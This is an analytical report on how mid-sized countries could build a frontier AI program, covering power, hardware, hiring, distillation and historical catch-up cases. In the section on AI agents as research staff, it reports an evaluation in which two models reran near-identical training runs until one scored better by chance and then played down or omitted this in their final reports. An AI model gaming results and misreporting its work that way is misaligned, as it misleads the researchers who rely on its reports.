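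The law can't explain all of the speed, because construction began 19 days before the law's date. Much of what the project needed already existed. Wilhelmshaven had a deep-water port, and the national gas network was 26 kilometers away. Two of the companies had already studied whether a terminal was feasible. Most importantly, the plant that turns the liquid back into gas was already on board a finished ship, the *Höegh Esperanza*, which the German government chartered.

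If Germany had needed to order that ship from a shipyard, the terminal would have opened years later, whatever parliament did. Data centres have no exact equivalent to a ship that is already built, but mobile turbines and transformers from closed factories come close.

Moving so quickly also caused collateral damage. IRS Aktuell (2025), the magazine of a German institute for spatial research, argues that this damage was out of proportion to what the emergency measures achieved. In a crash program for AI, the public might be less tolerant of such damage, because people would notice the lack of an AI model less than an unheated home.

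### The first Colossus cluster

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its first large cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, even faster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, and finds that the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips was running by September 2, 131 days later. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips, says construction took 122 days and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

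xAI took over a former Electrolux appliance factory with 750,000 square feet of floor space, which had closed in late 2023. A local business official told WREG, a Memphis television station, that the available electricity secured the deal. According to *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), published by the city's utility, MLGW, the site had large gas and water mains and a substation that could supply 8 megawatts immediately and 50 by August 1.

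The chips and other computing hardware needed about 139 megawatts by September 2024, far more than the 50 available. Gas turbines made up the difference. In late August, local campaigners and their lawyers counted at least 18 on the site, with a combined capacity of about 100 megawatts (Pearson, Adams and colleagues, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, 2024). The full 150 megawatts of grid power arrived only on May 1, 2025 (Greater Memphis Chamber, *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, 2025), when the cluster had already been running for eight months.

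xAI ran the turbines without air permits, though no legislature had waived any rules for it. Officials said an exemption allowed this for up to 364 days, but according to Fortune (2025), a lawyer for the campaigners said no such exemption exists for turbines. E&E News' *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* reports that the company had operated as many as 35 turbines before the county approved 15 of them in July 2025. The dispute continued a year later, when the American congressman Frank Pallone wrote to Musk criticizing the company for expanding its use of unpermitted turbines (Pallone (2026)).

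xAI's grid connection was more orderly. According to MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025), federal rules required engineering studies to show that the new load would not harm other customers. xAI paid for a new substation and transmission upgrades, and agreed to use less power when demand was high. A government could have shortened the paperwork, but engineers would still have had to check that the grid could carry the load.

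Colossus 2 shows that the method also works at a larger scale. Builders began clearing land in February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were running by October. The site reached 946 megawatts in June 2026, less than 16 months after work began. To power the site quickly, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

A state could copy much of this by choosing an empty factory with good connections, bringing in mobile generators and legalizing them in advance. xAI's timing would be harder to copy, because the company found its turbines in 2024, before other developers had bought up so much of the supply.

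### Germany, Japan and the UAE

All three countries could probably power a first cluster of one or two hundred megawatts fairly soon, but supplying several gigawatts would be much harder. The table compares a constant load of 5 gigawatts, the low end of Leicht's estimate, with rounded totals for the electricity each country has generated in recent years.

| Country | Electricity generated in a year | Share a 5-gigawatt load would use | Typical wait for first operation | Project under way |
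|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 500 terawatt-hours | 9% | 42 months | Schwarz Group center at Lübbenau, 200 megawatts at first |
| Japan | 1,000 terawatt-hours | 4% | No comparable estimate | Noetra center, 140 megawatts |
| UAE | 165 terawatt-hours | 27% | 22 months | Abu Dhabi campus, 200 megawatts at first, 5 gigawatts planned |

Annual totals are a poor measure of spare capacity, because a cluster needs power even when demand is highest. In Germany, supply is tightest on still, dark winter days, when wind and solar plants produce little. Germany also closed its last three nuclear reactors, which had a combined capacity of about 4 gigawatts, in April 2023. In an emergency it could run reserve coal plants for longer, as it did in 2022.

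Germany's grid is among the most congested in Europe, and some developers have reportedly gone to Belgium instead. Germany's best sites are therefore probably old industrial ones. Leicht suggests using places where industry has declined but strong power connections remain. The aluminum smelter at Neuss stopped production in 2023 and used roughly 240 megawatts at full output. If nobody else has claimed its grid connection, it could supply a cluster larger than the first stage of Colossus. The retailer Schwarz Group is already building its data center in Lübbenau on the site of a former coal power station.

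Japan generates the most electricity of the three but can't move it freely between regions, because the east runs at 50 hertz and the west at 60, and the converter stations between them can carry only about 2 gigawatts. Developers near Tokyo have reported waiting many years for large grid connections. Chatham House describes Japan's policy as cautious and focused on getting more from existing infrastructure and reforming planning rules.

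Japan's main reserve of power is its idle nuclear reactors. The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant northwest of Tokyo has a capacity of about 8 gigawatts, and its owner restarted the first of its seven reactors in early 2026. Restarting others depends on safety reviews and local consent. A determined government could speed these up, but after Fukushima it would suffer serious political damage for doing so. Japan also has factories that could be converted into data centres. SoftBank bought much of Sharp's former display plant at Sakai, near Osaka, to house a data centre of about 150 megawatts.

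The UAE has the smallest power system and the fewest people who can object to a project. Its officials can direct state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, whereas an American project has to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. Air conditioning makes demand peak in summer, so the country has a great deal of spare capacity in winter. That capacity alone is not enough for a cluster, which runs all year and needs the most power for cooling during the same summer peak.

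A ruler willing to shut down another industry could free up far more power. Before the 2026 war with Iran, Emirates Global Aluminium produced about 2.7 million tons of aluminium a year. At a typical 14 megawatt-hours per ton, that takes a constant supply of over 4 gigawatts, most of what the Abu Dhabi campus would need. Closing the smelters would be very expensive, and the state would still have to get the power to the campus. Germany and Japan have no single industrial user of that size.

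### One large site or several

Power is easier to find for several medium-sized sites than for one large one, because many places can supply 200 megawatts and very few can supply 5 gigawatts. But training is easier at a single site, because chips working on the same model have to combine their results after every step, and a step often takes about ten seconds. For a model with a trillion parameters, each update contains about 2 trillion bytes. Sending that between two cities would take about 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, which would leave the chips idle most of the time, but less than two seconds over a link a hundred times faster.

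A program could train a model across several linked sites if it leased enough optical fiber, and newer training methods reduce the traffic between sites by combining results less often. Microsoft designed its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work together, and other leading companies may have to do the same. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. With Blackwell chips, that would take about 2.2 gigawatts of IT power, twice what the largest site has now.

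Most of a program's compute goes to experiments and everyday use of finished models, which can run in separate places. A sensible plan would put the largest runs at the best-connected site and spread everything else across old factories and power stations. Leicht would also spread the work across countries, choosing some hosts for speed and others for the amount of power they can eventually supply.

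Spreading out also limits the damage from an attack. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Its military has also publicly threatened the OpenAI site in Abu Dhabi. A large center is easy to find, since analysts identify such sites from satellite pictures of their cooling equipment. Its transformers and chillers stand outdoors, and destroying a few large transformers could shut down the whole site until replacements arrived.

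Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a short war and a long one. The short war, with a six-month delay and higher costs, would leave a UAE data center worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. The long war, with a year's delay, would widen the gap to 7.8 percent and drop the UAE to sixth of the ten countries. The scenarios include delays, construction costs and insurance premiums, but not the destruction of the center. If a crash program's only large cluster were destroyed, the program would also lose the time it had spent building it.

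Insurance is a poor remedy. One estimate put the price of war cover in the Gulf after the fighting began at $5 million for every $100 million insured, 19 times the earlier price. At that rate, insuring a site that cost as much as Colossus 2, about $36 billion, would cost $1.8 billion. Insurers had also lowered the amounts they would cover. The UAE could protect a program better with air defenses and a second site outside the region, although the second site would need another government's permission.

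## Recruiting researchers and acquiring know-how

A program that has chips and power still needs people who know how to train a leading model. In the 1960s an American laboratory tested how much of the knowledge behind nuclear weapons was already public.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn to design an atomic bomb. Both had recently finished doctorates in physics, and neither had worked on weapons. They could read only unclassified publications, though the laboratory gave them computing and technical help. Robert Selden, another recent PhD, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb.

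The bomb's designers expected to need a year and took nearly three, though the work added up to only about three person-years. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, a machine shop could have built a bomb from their final design. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who coordinated the project, told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The design cost little compared with a plant to make the plutonium, which would have cost about $60 million at 1960s prices.

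The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, reads the result as an official finding that bomb design had essentially no secrets left. Frank was more cautious, and told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on understanding. Scholars call the missing part tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn from practice and colleagues and can't easily write down. Livermore took tacit knowledge so seriously that it let the team communicate with its experts only in writing, in case an expert's facial expression gave away an answer.

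This isolation slowed the work. Frank (1967) notes in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* that the three physicists never had to defend their ideas before a larger group of equally talented colleagues. They also kept underestimating how long they would need. At one point they thought they were "a month or two" from a final design, and they later admitted that they would have submitted an earlier version if they had known how much longer it would take. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design.

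The team chose a plutonium bomb over a simpler uranium one partly because it was a more appealing problem. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The director of an AI crash program could have similar trouble with talented researchers who would rather invent a new kind of AI than repeat what OpenAI did last year.

### What the same experiment would look like in AI

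In an AI version of Dobson and Selden's bomb design exercise, three people with new doctorates in machine learning would try to write a complete plan for training a leading model from the public literature. They would probably get a long way, but nobody could tell from reading the plan whether it would work. Dobson and Selden thought their atomic bomb design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. A training plan is more like the hydrogen bomb, because the team would have to run many experiments before anyone should trust it.

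Knowing that a bomb was possible greatly helped the Livermore team, and AI latecomers likewise benefit from knowing that a capability can be achieved. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model could learn to reason through hard problems at length, but it didn't explain how. Four months later DeepSeek released a model with similar skills and published its method.

### What developers publish and what they keep

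Much of the science is public. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data, code and training records of its OLMo models, though these are well behind the frontier. But the leading companies keep secret most of what would help a new team choose among the published methods and make them work at scale.

| Part of the work | What anyone can read or download | What leading developers keep to themselves |
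|---|---|---|
| Model design | Architectures and weights of open models | Recent changes to closed models |
| Data | Web archives, public datasets, papers on filtering | Their own filters, mixtures, and licensed or artificial data |
| Reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts) | The main algorithms | Large collections of tasks, reliable graders, settings that work at scale |
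| Running large clusters | Training software and a few logbooks | Tools and habits for finding faults among tens of thousands of chips |
| Choosing experiments | Published results, mostly successes | Failed experiments and the judgment of the people who ran them |

Meta published one such logbook in 2022, from training its OPT model on about 1,000 chips. Hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. A newcomer can read the logbook to learn what went wrong, but would still need practice to recognize a failing run early. Leading clusters are also now about a hundred times larger than the one Meta used.

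Knowledge of which experiments failed may be the most valuable secret. Experiments use most of a leading company's research compute, so someone who remembers the failures can save a new laboratory some of that compute.

### Hiring from the leading laboratories

Leicht calls hiring from the leading laboratories "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Researchers who change employers can't lawfully take documents with them, but they remember what worked. American laboratories hire from one another so often that few of their methods stay secret for long. California makes these moves easier by refusing to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

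Leicht expects recruiting to become a less effective way to acquire know-how. The laboratories are compartmentalizing their work, so each employee knows less of the whole, and as AI agents do more of the work, researchers need to share less with one another. A government that waits two years may therefore pay the same for a recruit who knows less.

Recruits may also arrive late. Google DeepMind has reportedly required some staff in Britain to spend up to a year on paid leave before joining a competitor. A delay that long would be serious for a program that aims to catch up within a few years.

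The US government could bar researchers by law from joining foreign AI programs. In October 2022 it barred "US persons", a term that covers permanent residents as well as citizens, from helping China make advanced chips without a licence, and many Americans at Chinese chip companies stopped work. A similar rule for AI training would force a German researcher with a green card to choose between going home to join the program and keeping the right to live in the United States. But American restrictions could also make recruitment easier. The June directive briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models, which may have made some of them more willing to leave.

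### What the staff would cost

Leicht budgets $500 billion for the whole coalition project, including about $65 billion for personnel over four years. The last column of the table divides his figures by the number of people and years.

| Group | People | Budget | Average per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | About 7 | $2.5 billion | $89 million |
| Senior researchers | About 150 | $10 billion | $17 million |
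| Other technical staff | About 3,000 | $40 billion | $3.3 million |
| Compensation for shares that recruits give up | All of the above | At least $10 billion | $0.8 million |

These items add up to $62.5 billion, which is close enough for a rough plan. However, the $10 billion for senior researchers is more than twice what they would cost at the pay Leicht proposes. At $5 million to $8 million a year, 150 people would cost $3 billion to $4.8 billion over four years. Correcting this lowers the total to about $56 billion.

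Actual offers suggest that the best people cost more than Leicht assumes and the rest cost less. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. That is over $60 million a year, much closer to Leicht's rate for founders than to his rate for senior researchers. Offers this large are rare and usually come with conditions, so they are a poor guide to the cost of hiring 150 people.

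The 3,000 technical staff matter more to the total. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee a year. A state program would have to pay more in cash, because it can't offer shares that might rise sharply in value. Even so, $3.3 million looks generous. At $1.5 million a year, the same staff would cost $18 billion instead of $40 billion.

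Time may limit hiring more than money does. OpenAI, probably the most famous employer in the field, grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 4,000 two years later. A state laboratory with no track record would be unlikely to hire 3,000 qualified people much faster, though it could start work on rented chips with the first hundred or so. Some companies have hired heavily and still trailed, so a large staff doesn't guarantee results.

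### Recalling nationals and buying companies

Many researchers at American laboratories come from countries that might want them back. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion piece to the Oxford blueprint, finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers originate from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This is encouraging for a broad coalition, but it is weak evidence about any one country. The figure also includes people who left home decades ago and may not want to return. Citations are an imperfect measure of who can train leading models, because many of the people who do so now publish very little.

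The three countries in this comparison would each have to recruit differently. The UAE has few citizens in the field and recruits its researchers from abroad. Stanford's 2025 *AI Index*, using LinkedIn profiles, ranked it near the top of the world for net arrivals of people with AI skills per LinkedIn member. Most of these arrivals have never trained a large model, but some have. In 2023 a state institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which it had trained from scratch on up to 4,096 chips.

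Germany trains many good researchers but has few employers that let them work on large models. Its best-known language model company, Aleph Alpha, shifted in 2024 from building large general models to helping customers use AI. Germany could therefore appeal mainly to Germans abroad and to other Europeans. Japan has fewer researchers abroad and a greater language barrier, though Tokyo can attract foreigners, such as the two founders of the AI company Sakana who came from Google. The leading laboratories don't publish the nationalities of the people who train their models, so any estimate of how many would come home is a guess.

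A government can also buy companies whose teams already work together. Leicht estimates that $25 billion would buy about half of the middle powers' AI sector, including the teams, data and intellectual property worth having. He would break up the companies afterwards, because their failure to reach the frontier puts off the best recruits. But employees can resign after a takeover, and some joined a small company to avoid working for a government.

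Most of the companies Leicht proposes buying are also out of reach for one country acting alone. Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian. Germany has Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. Japan has Sakana and Preferred Networks, which has trained its own language models. Buying such companies would give a program dozens of experienced people within months, enough to start an adequate substitute but too few to reach the frontier.

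### Learning from other developers' models

A program with few experts can start from an open-weight model some months behind the frontier and train it further. This saves the cost of the first stage of training, but the downloaded model doesn't include its developer's reasons for building it that way. A team that only adapts such models gets practice only in the later stages, so it would still be inexperienced if it had to train a model from scratch.

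In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions or tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Worked solutions to hard problems are scarce on the internet and expensive to buy from human experts, so a strong model is a cheap source of training data.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. How much distillation helped the Chinese companies is disputed. In November, an American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor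 among several. The second view seems more plausible, because thousands of other developers could have done the same and very few came close to the frontier.

Distillation has technical limits too. Leading companies often hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part for training another model. They can also close accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions. A distilled model tends to do best on tasks like those it was trained on, which may partly explain why open-weight models trail further on private tests than on public ones. Distillation alone also won't take a developer past the model it copies.

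In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht distinguishes two kinds of fast follower. One does all its own research and spends almost as much as a leader, but is a few months behind. The other saves money by imitating and distilling what it can see at the frontier. This second approach stops working when the leaders keep their best models private.

A US ally would risk a political dispute if it distilled American models in breach of their terms of use. It could buy permission, or distill open-weight models whose licences allow it and accept a weaker teacher model. It could also steal model weights or trade secrets, but the US government would treat that as a hostile act and could cut off any American chips the ally still needed.

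### AI agents as research staff

If AI agents could do the work of scarce researchers, a state could replace much of this recruitment with compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a way to track how much of this work agents have taken over inside one company. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 and collaborated on more than 90 percent. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time, roughly ten times the number of technical staff in Leicht's plan.

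IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task here means doing most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and agents did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work reached full autonomy. Because a model did the rating, the speed of the rise is probably more reliable than the exact figure.

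Knowing which task is worth doing is a harder skill than leading one. Epoch AI tested this skill in October with an experiment that resembles Livermore's, asking agents to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently published a technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, and cut them off from the internet. It gave each 3,000 hours of chip time to find a method that beat a strong existing one.

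Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training so much that the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for time. Sol had also apparently copied the method from earlier work. Fable's method brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable described this in its notes as fishing for better results but mentioned it only in passing in its final report, and Sol left it out of its report.

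The follow-up tests are just as relevant to a latecomer, because they showed that a written account of a method was not enough to reproduce it, as Frank had warned about blueprints. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had evidently memorized details of the SDPO paper but still didn't match its results. Fable 5 didn't match them either when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

Agents have failed at longer projects for similar reasons. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When reviewers criticized their findings, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else.

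AI models do much better when the problem is fixed and the results come back quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and 24 human experts eight such problems in AI research. The participants only chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error on its compute efficiency is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times that of the experts.

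*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well AI agents choose research problems by comparing over 90,000 of their proposals with what human researchers went on to publish. The agents fell well short of the human researchers. They could identify a promising direction but had trouble turning it into a concrete approach. The test is slightly unfair, because a good idea that no human pursued would count against the agent, but the result fits the failures above.

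A crash program could use agents to write code, run experiments and tune known methods, so it would need fewer engineers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an agent that carried out a smaller model's later training from a fairly vague instruction. But OpenAI already had the data, tools and graders. A new program would need experienced people to build them and to notice when an agent's report was misleading. Agents could probably replace many of Leicht's 3,000 technical staff, but they look like a poor substitute for the 150 senior researchers.

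That may change quickly. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step in real research sessions as well as a human. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude did so in 64 percent of cases in April 2026, up from 51 percent five months earlier.

### Why a latecomer could fall further behind

The leading companies use their best agents before anyone else can, and may never sell some of them. If those agents speed up research, the leaders build better agents sooner, which speeds up research again. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the earlier pace of progress that is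 plausibly due to AI.

Suppose a latecomer is 12 months behind on the day the leader's pace doubles. The table measures the gap in months of progress at the leader's old pace. The time lag is how long ago the leader was at the latecomer's current level.

| Latecomer's pace, relative to the leader's old pace | Gap after two years | Time lag after one year | Time lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
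| The same | 36 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 1.5 times | 24 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Twice | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |

In the middle row, the time lag shrinks at first because the latecomer is repeating progress that the leader made at its old, slower pace. But the gap in capability grows from 12 months to 18 after one year and 24 after two, so a government that tracked only the time lag would think its program was catching up.

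Weaker agents would hold a program back, but how much depends on the measure. In TasteVal, the best models have doubled how efficiently they use experimental compute every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a program with agents three to seven months behind would need two to five times as much compute to make the same experimental progress. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of compute, has doubled only every 14.6 months, which would put the program's results about 13 to 28 percent behind. Weaker agents would therefore hold back a latecomer with plenty of chips less than one that was short of them.

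Several things could weaken this argument. METR's estimate of the speedup is uncertain, and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. *Q* (2026), a research note from August, tracked the best public results on seven optimization problems, such as training a small language model quickly, and found no clear acceleration. However, AI had contributed to the records in only two of the seven, and companies have a strong incentive to keep their best discoveries out of public contests.

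Access to the leading companies' agents would matter more than any of this. If those companies kept selling agents only a few months older than their own, a latecomer would get most of the same speedup. Leicht suggests that OpenAI might sign a large contract even if Anthropic refused, and that a coalition with enough chips could offer to run the foreign agents itself. The $3 billion he sets aside for this is about an eighth of the annual personnel bill. The contract would be most valuable in the first year or so, before the program had its own agents, but the US government could cancel it at any time. The program should therefore probably build a good coding model first, so that it can keep working if it loses access to the foreign agents.

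## How fast earlier latecomers caught up

An estimate that adds up the delays for chips, power and people can easily leave something out. One check is to compare it with programs that started behind and tried to catch up, as several governments did with the atomic bomb and several companies have done in AI.

### Bomb programs that succeeded

The Manhattan Project took about three years, from mid-1942 to the first test in July 1945. It employed more than 130,000 people and cost nearly $2 billion, and over 90 percent of the money went on factories and fissile material.

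Stalin approved a small research effort in 1942 but made the bomb a priority only on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The first Soviet test came just over four years later, on August 29, 1949. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet designers copied. Historians often credit the spies with saving one or two years. Even so, the Soviet Union took a year longer than the United States, mainly because it was short of uranium and had no plutonium plant. Its first production reactor didn't start until June 1948. The CIA estimated in 1950 that between 330,000 and 460,000 people worked on the program, many of them in mines.

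Britain relied on its scientists who had worked at Los Alamos rather than on stolen documents. It still took five years and nine months from its decision in January 1947 to its first test, partly because it could spare far less labor and money.

France began secret weapons work in December 1954 and tested a bomb in February 1960. It had little foreign help, though a few of its scientists had learned about plutonium in a wartime Allied laboratory in Montreal. Plutonium was the bottleneck for France too, but work on it had started early. A five-year plan from 1952, with a budget of roughly $100 million, paid for reactors at Marcoule that officials presented as civilian. Two of those reactors were running or nearly ready when the prime minister signed the formal order for a test in April 1958. France therefore took 5.1 years from the start of secret work, or 1.8 years from the formal order.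 The shorter figure is closer to what a latent state could hope for.

China took the longest. Mao decided to build a bomb in January 1955, and China first tested one nine years and nine months later, in October 1964. The program cost perhaps $4 billion. The Soviet Union provided training, equipment and help with an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but withdrew its experts in 1960. Chinese engineers had to finish the plant themselves, and it did not produce weapons-grade uranium until January 1964. China's experience shows the risk of relying on a foreign supplier that can withdraw its help before the work is done.

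The Soviet Union, France and China were all sprinters in Narang's classification, and all three were aiming at a fixed target, the fission bomb. Meanwhile, the United States moved the frontier to the hydrogen bomb, which it tested at full scale in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable two-stage design in 1955, about 10 years after its original decision to build a bomb. China did so in 1967, after about 12 years, and France in 1968, after about 14. China took much longer than France to build its first bomb but tested a hydrogen bomb 14 months earlier.

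### Bomb programs that stalled

Germany had a head start. Its chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the army was funding research on it within a year. In 1942 the army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the project to a civilian council. Rival groups kept competing for the small supplies of uranium and heavy water they needed for a reactor, and Allied sabotage made heavy water scarcer. They never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Although Germany had the scientists, its government never committed the factories and labor.

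Sweden worked on a nuclear bomb in peacetime for some twenty years and ended with considerable latency but no weapon. Its defense researchers began studying the bomb in the late 1940s and learned a good deal about how to design one. But the reactors meant to supply plutonium ran late, the governing party split over whether to build a bomb, and the government gave up the option when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

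### How to measure an AI developer's lag

Two combined scores can be used to compare AI developers over time. One is Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Frontier scores on the index have risen by about 15 points a year since spring 2024, so a five-point gap corresponds to about four months of progress.

The other is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. The company changes its tests from time to time, so scores from different versions are not comparable, though gaps and rankings within one version are.

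On either measure, a developer's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a better model, and then drops suddenly. A latecomer can therefore look far behind one month and competitive the next.

### xAI

Elon Musk set up xAI in March 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading laboratories. It raised about $12 billion in 2024, and Bacon (2025) reports another $10 billion in July 2025. Its Colossus cluster in Memphis started running in September 2024, 18 months after the company was founded.

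Ten months after that, xAI released Grok 4. According to OODA Loop's *xAI gave us early access to Grok 4*, the model scored 73 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at 70. This put xAI in the lead for the first time, 28 months after it started. Training for the test probably doesn't fully explain the result. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that Grok 4 also beat its publicly available competitors on the ARC Prize Foundation's separate reasoning test, which the foundation ran with problems xAI had never seen.

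xAI lost the lead 29 days later, when GPT-5 came out and beat Grok 4 by about three points on Epoch AI's index. By the first half of 2026 xAI was well behind, with Grok 4.3 scoring only 38 on the Intelligence Index. It recovered with Grok 4.5, which scored 54 in July (Artificial Analysis, *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth*, 2026), and Grok 4.6, which scored 61 in August, two points behind the leader (Artificial Analysis, *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier*, 2026). By late October xAI had dropped out of the leading group again. OpenAI and Anthropic held the top five places on a new version of the index, and Google came next at 50, so no xAI model in the ranking can have scored higher than 50.

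### DeepSeek

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in July 2023. DeepSeek released its R1 model 18 months later, about two months behind the trend on Epoch AI's index. Two months may understate the gap, since Epoch AI's own comparison of Chinese and American models up to the end of 2025 found the Chinese models always at least four months behind, and seven months behind on average.

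DeepSeek took longer to catch up than its founding date suggests. Its parent, High-Flyer, had been building AI clusters for trading since about 2019 and already owned roughly 10,000 Nvidia chips when DeepSeek was founded. R1 took closer to four years if the count starts from High-Flyer's large 2021 cluster.

DeepSeek's costs are just as easy to understate. The company said the final training of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, but outside analysts estimate that the company's servers alone cost more than $1 billion. Leicht calls such training figures for Chinese models "wildly misleading" as a guide to what a new program would spend.

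Still, R1 needed very little compute, as did Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 a year later. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used almost 90 times as many operations to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, though the two models came out within a month of each other and scored about the same (139). The version of Grok 3 in that comparison answered without reasoning at length, whereas R1 had learned to reason at length.

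DeepSeek's gap with the leading models has fluctuated since. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that V3 was 9.8 months behind the first proprietary model of the same quality, while V4 Pro, released in 2026, was only 2.2 months behind. In October 2026, DeepSeek's best model on the new Intelligence Index, V4.1 Flash, scored 32, against 58 for the leader.

### Meta's restart

Meta had employed a large AI research group since 2013, and in July 2024 its best Llama model was about five months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. The next generation of Llama disappointed, and by February 2026 Meta had gone so long without a competitive release that its lag had reached nearly 20 months.

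By then Meta was already well into rebuilding its AI effort. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for just under half of the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and began recruiting researchers with enormous pay offers. At the end of that month it announced a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the laboratory's first model on April 8, 2026, just over nine months later. Epoch AI gave Muse Spark a score of 155, which Anthropic and OpenAI had first reached on February 5, so Meta's lag had shrunk from 20 months to two.

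24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.3, the fourth version in five months, ranked behind only two Anthropic models on the index in September. Only a limited group of partners could use it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found Muse Spark 1.3 about level with OpenAI's newest model on coding.

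Few governments could copy this. Meta's capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 it planned to spend at least $115 billion that year. That is not far below the $125 billion a year that Leicht's coalition would cost. Meta trained its next models, released in October, at a gigawatt-scale site called Prometheus. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the previous 14 months a "ground-up overhaul", but the company kept its data centers, its cash and many experienced engineers.

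### Mistral and the UAE

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. The company had raised about €1.1 billion by mid-2024. That July, 15 months after its founding, Mistral's best model was less than five months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, about the same lag as Meta's.

By February 2026 Mistral had fallen almost 18 months behind the frontier, although it had raised another €1.7 billion the previous September. It had put much of its effort into efficient models for business customers, which may well have been the better commercial choice. Leicht judges that neither Mistral nor Cohere ever got close to parity. That seems a little harsh for Mistral in 2024 but fair for the period since.

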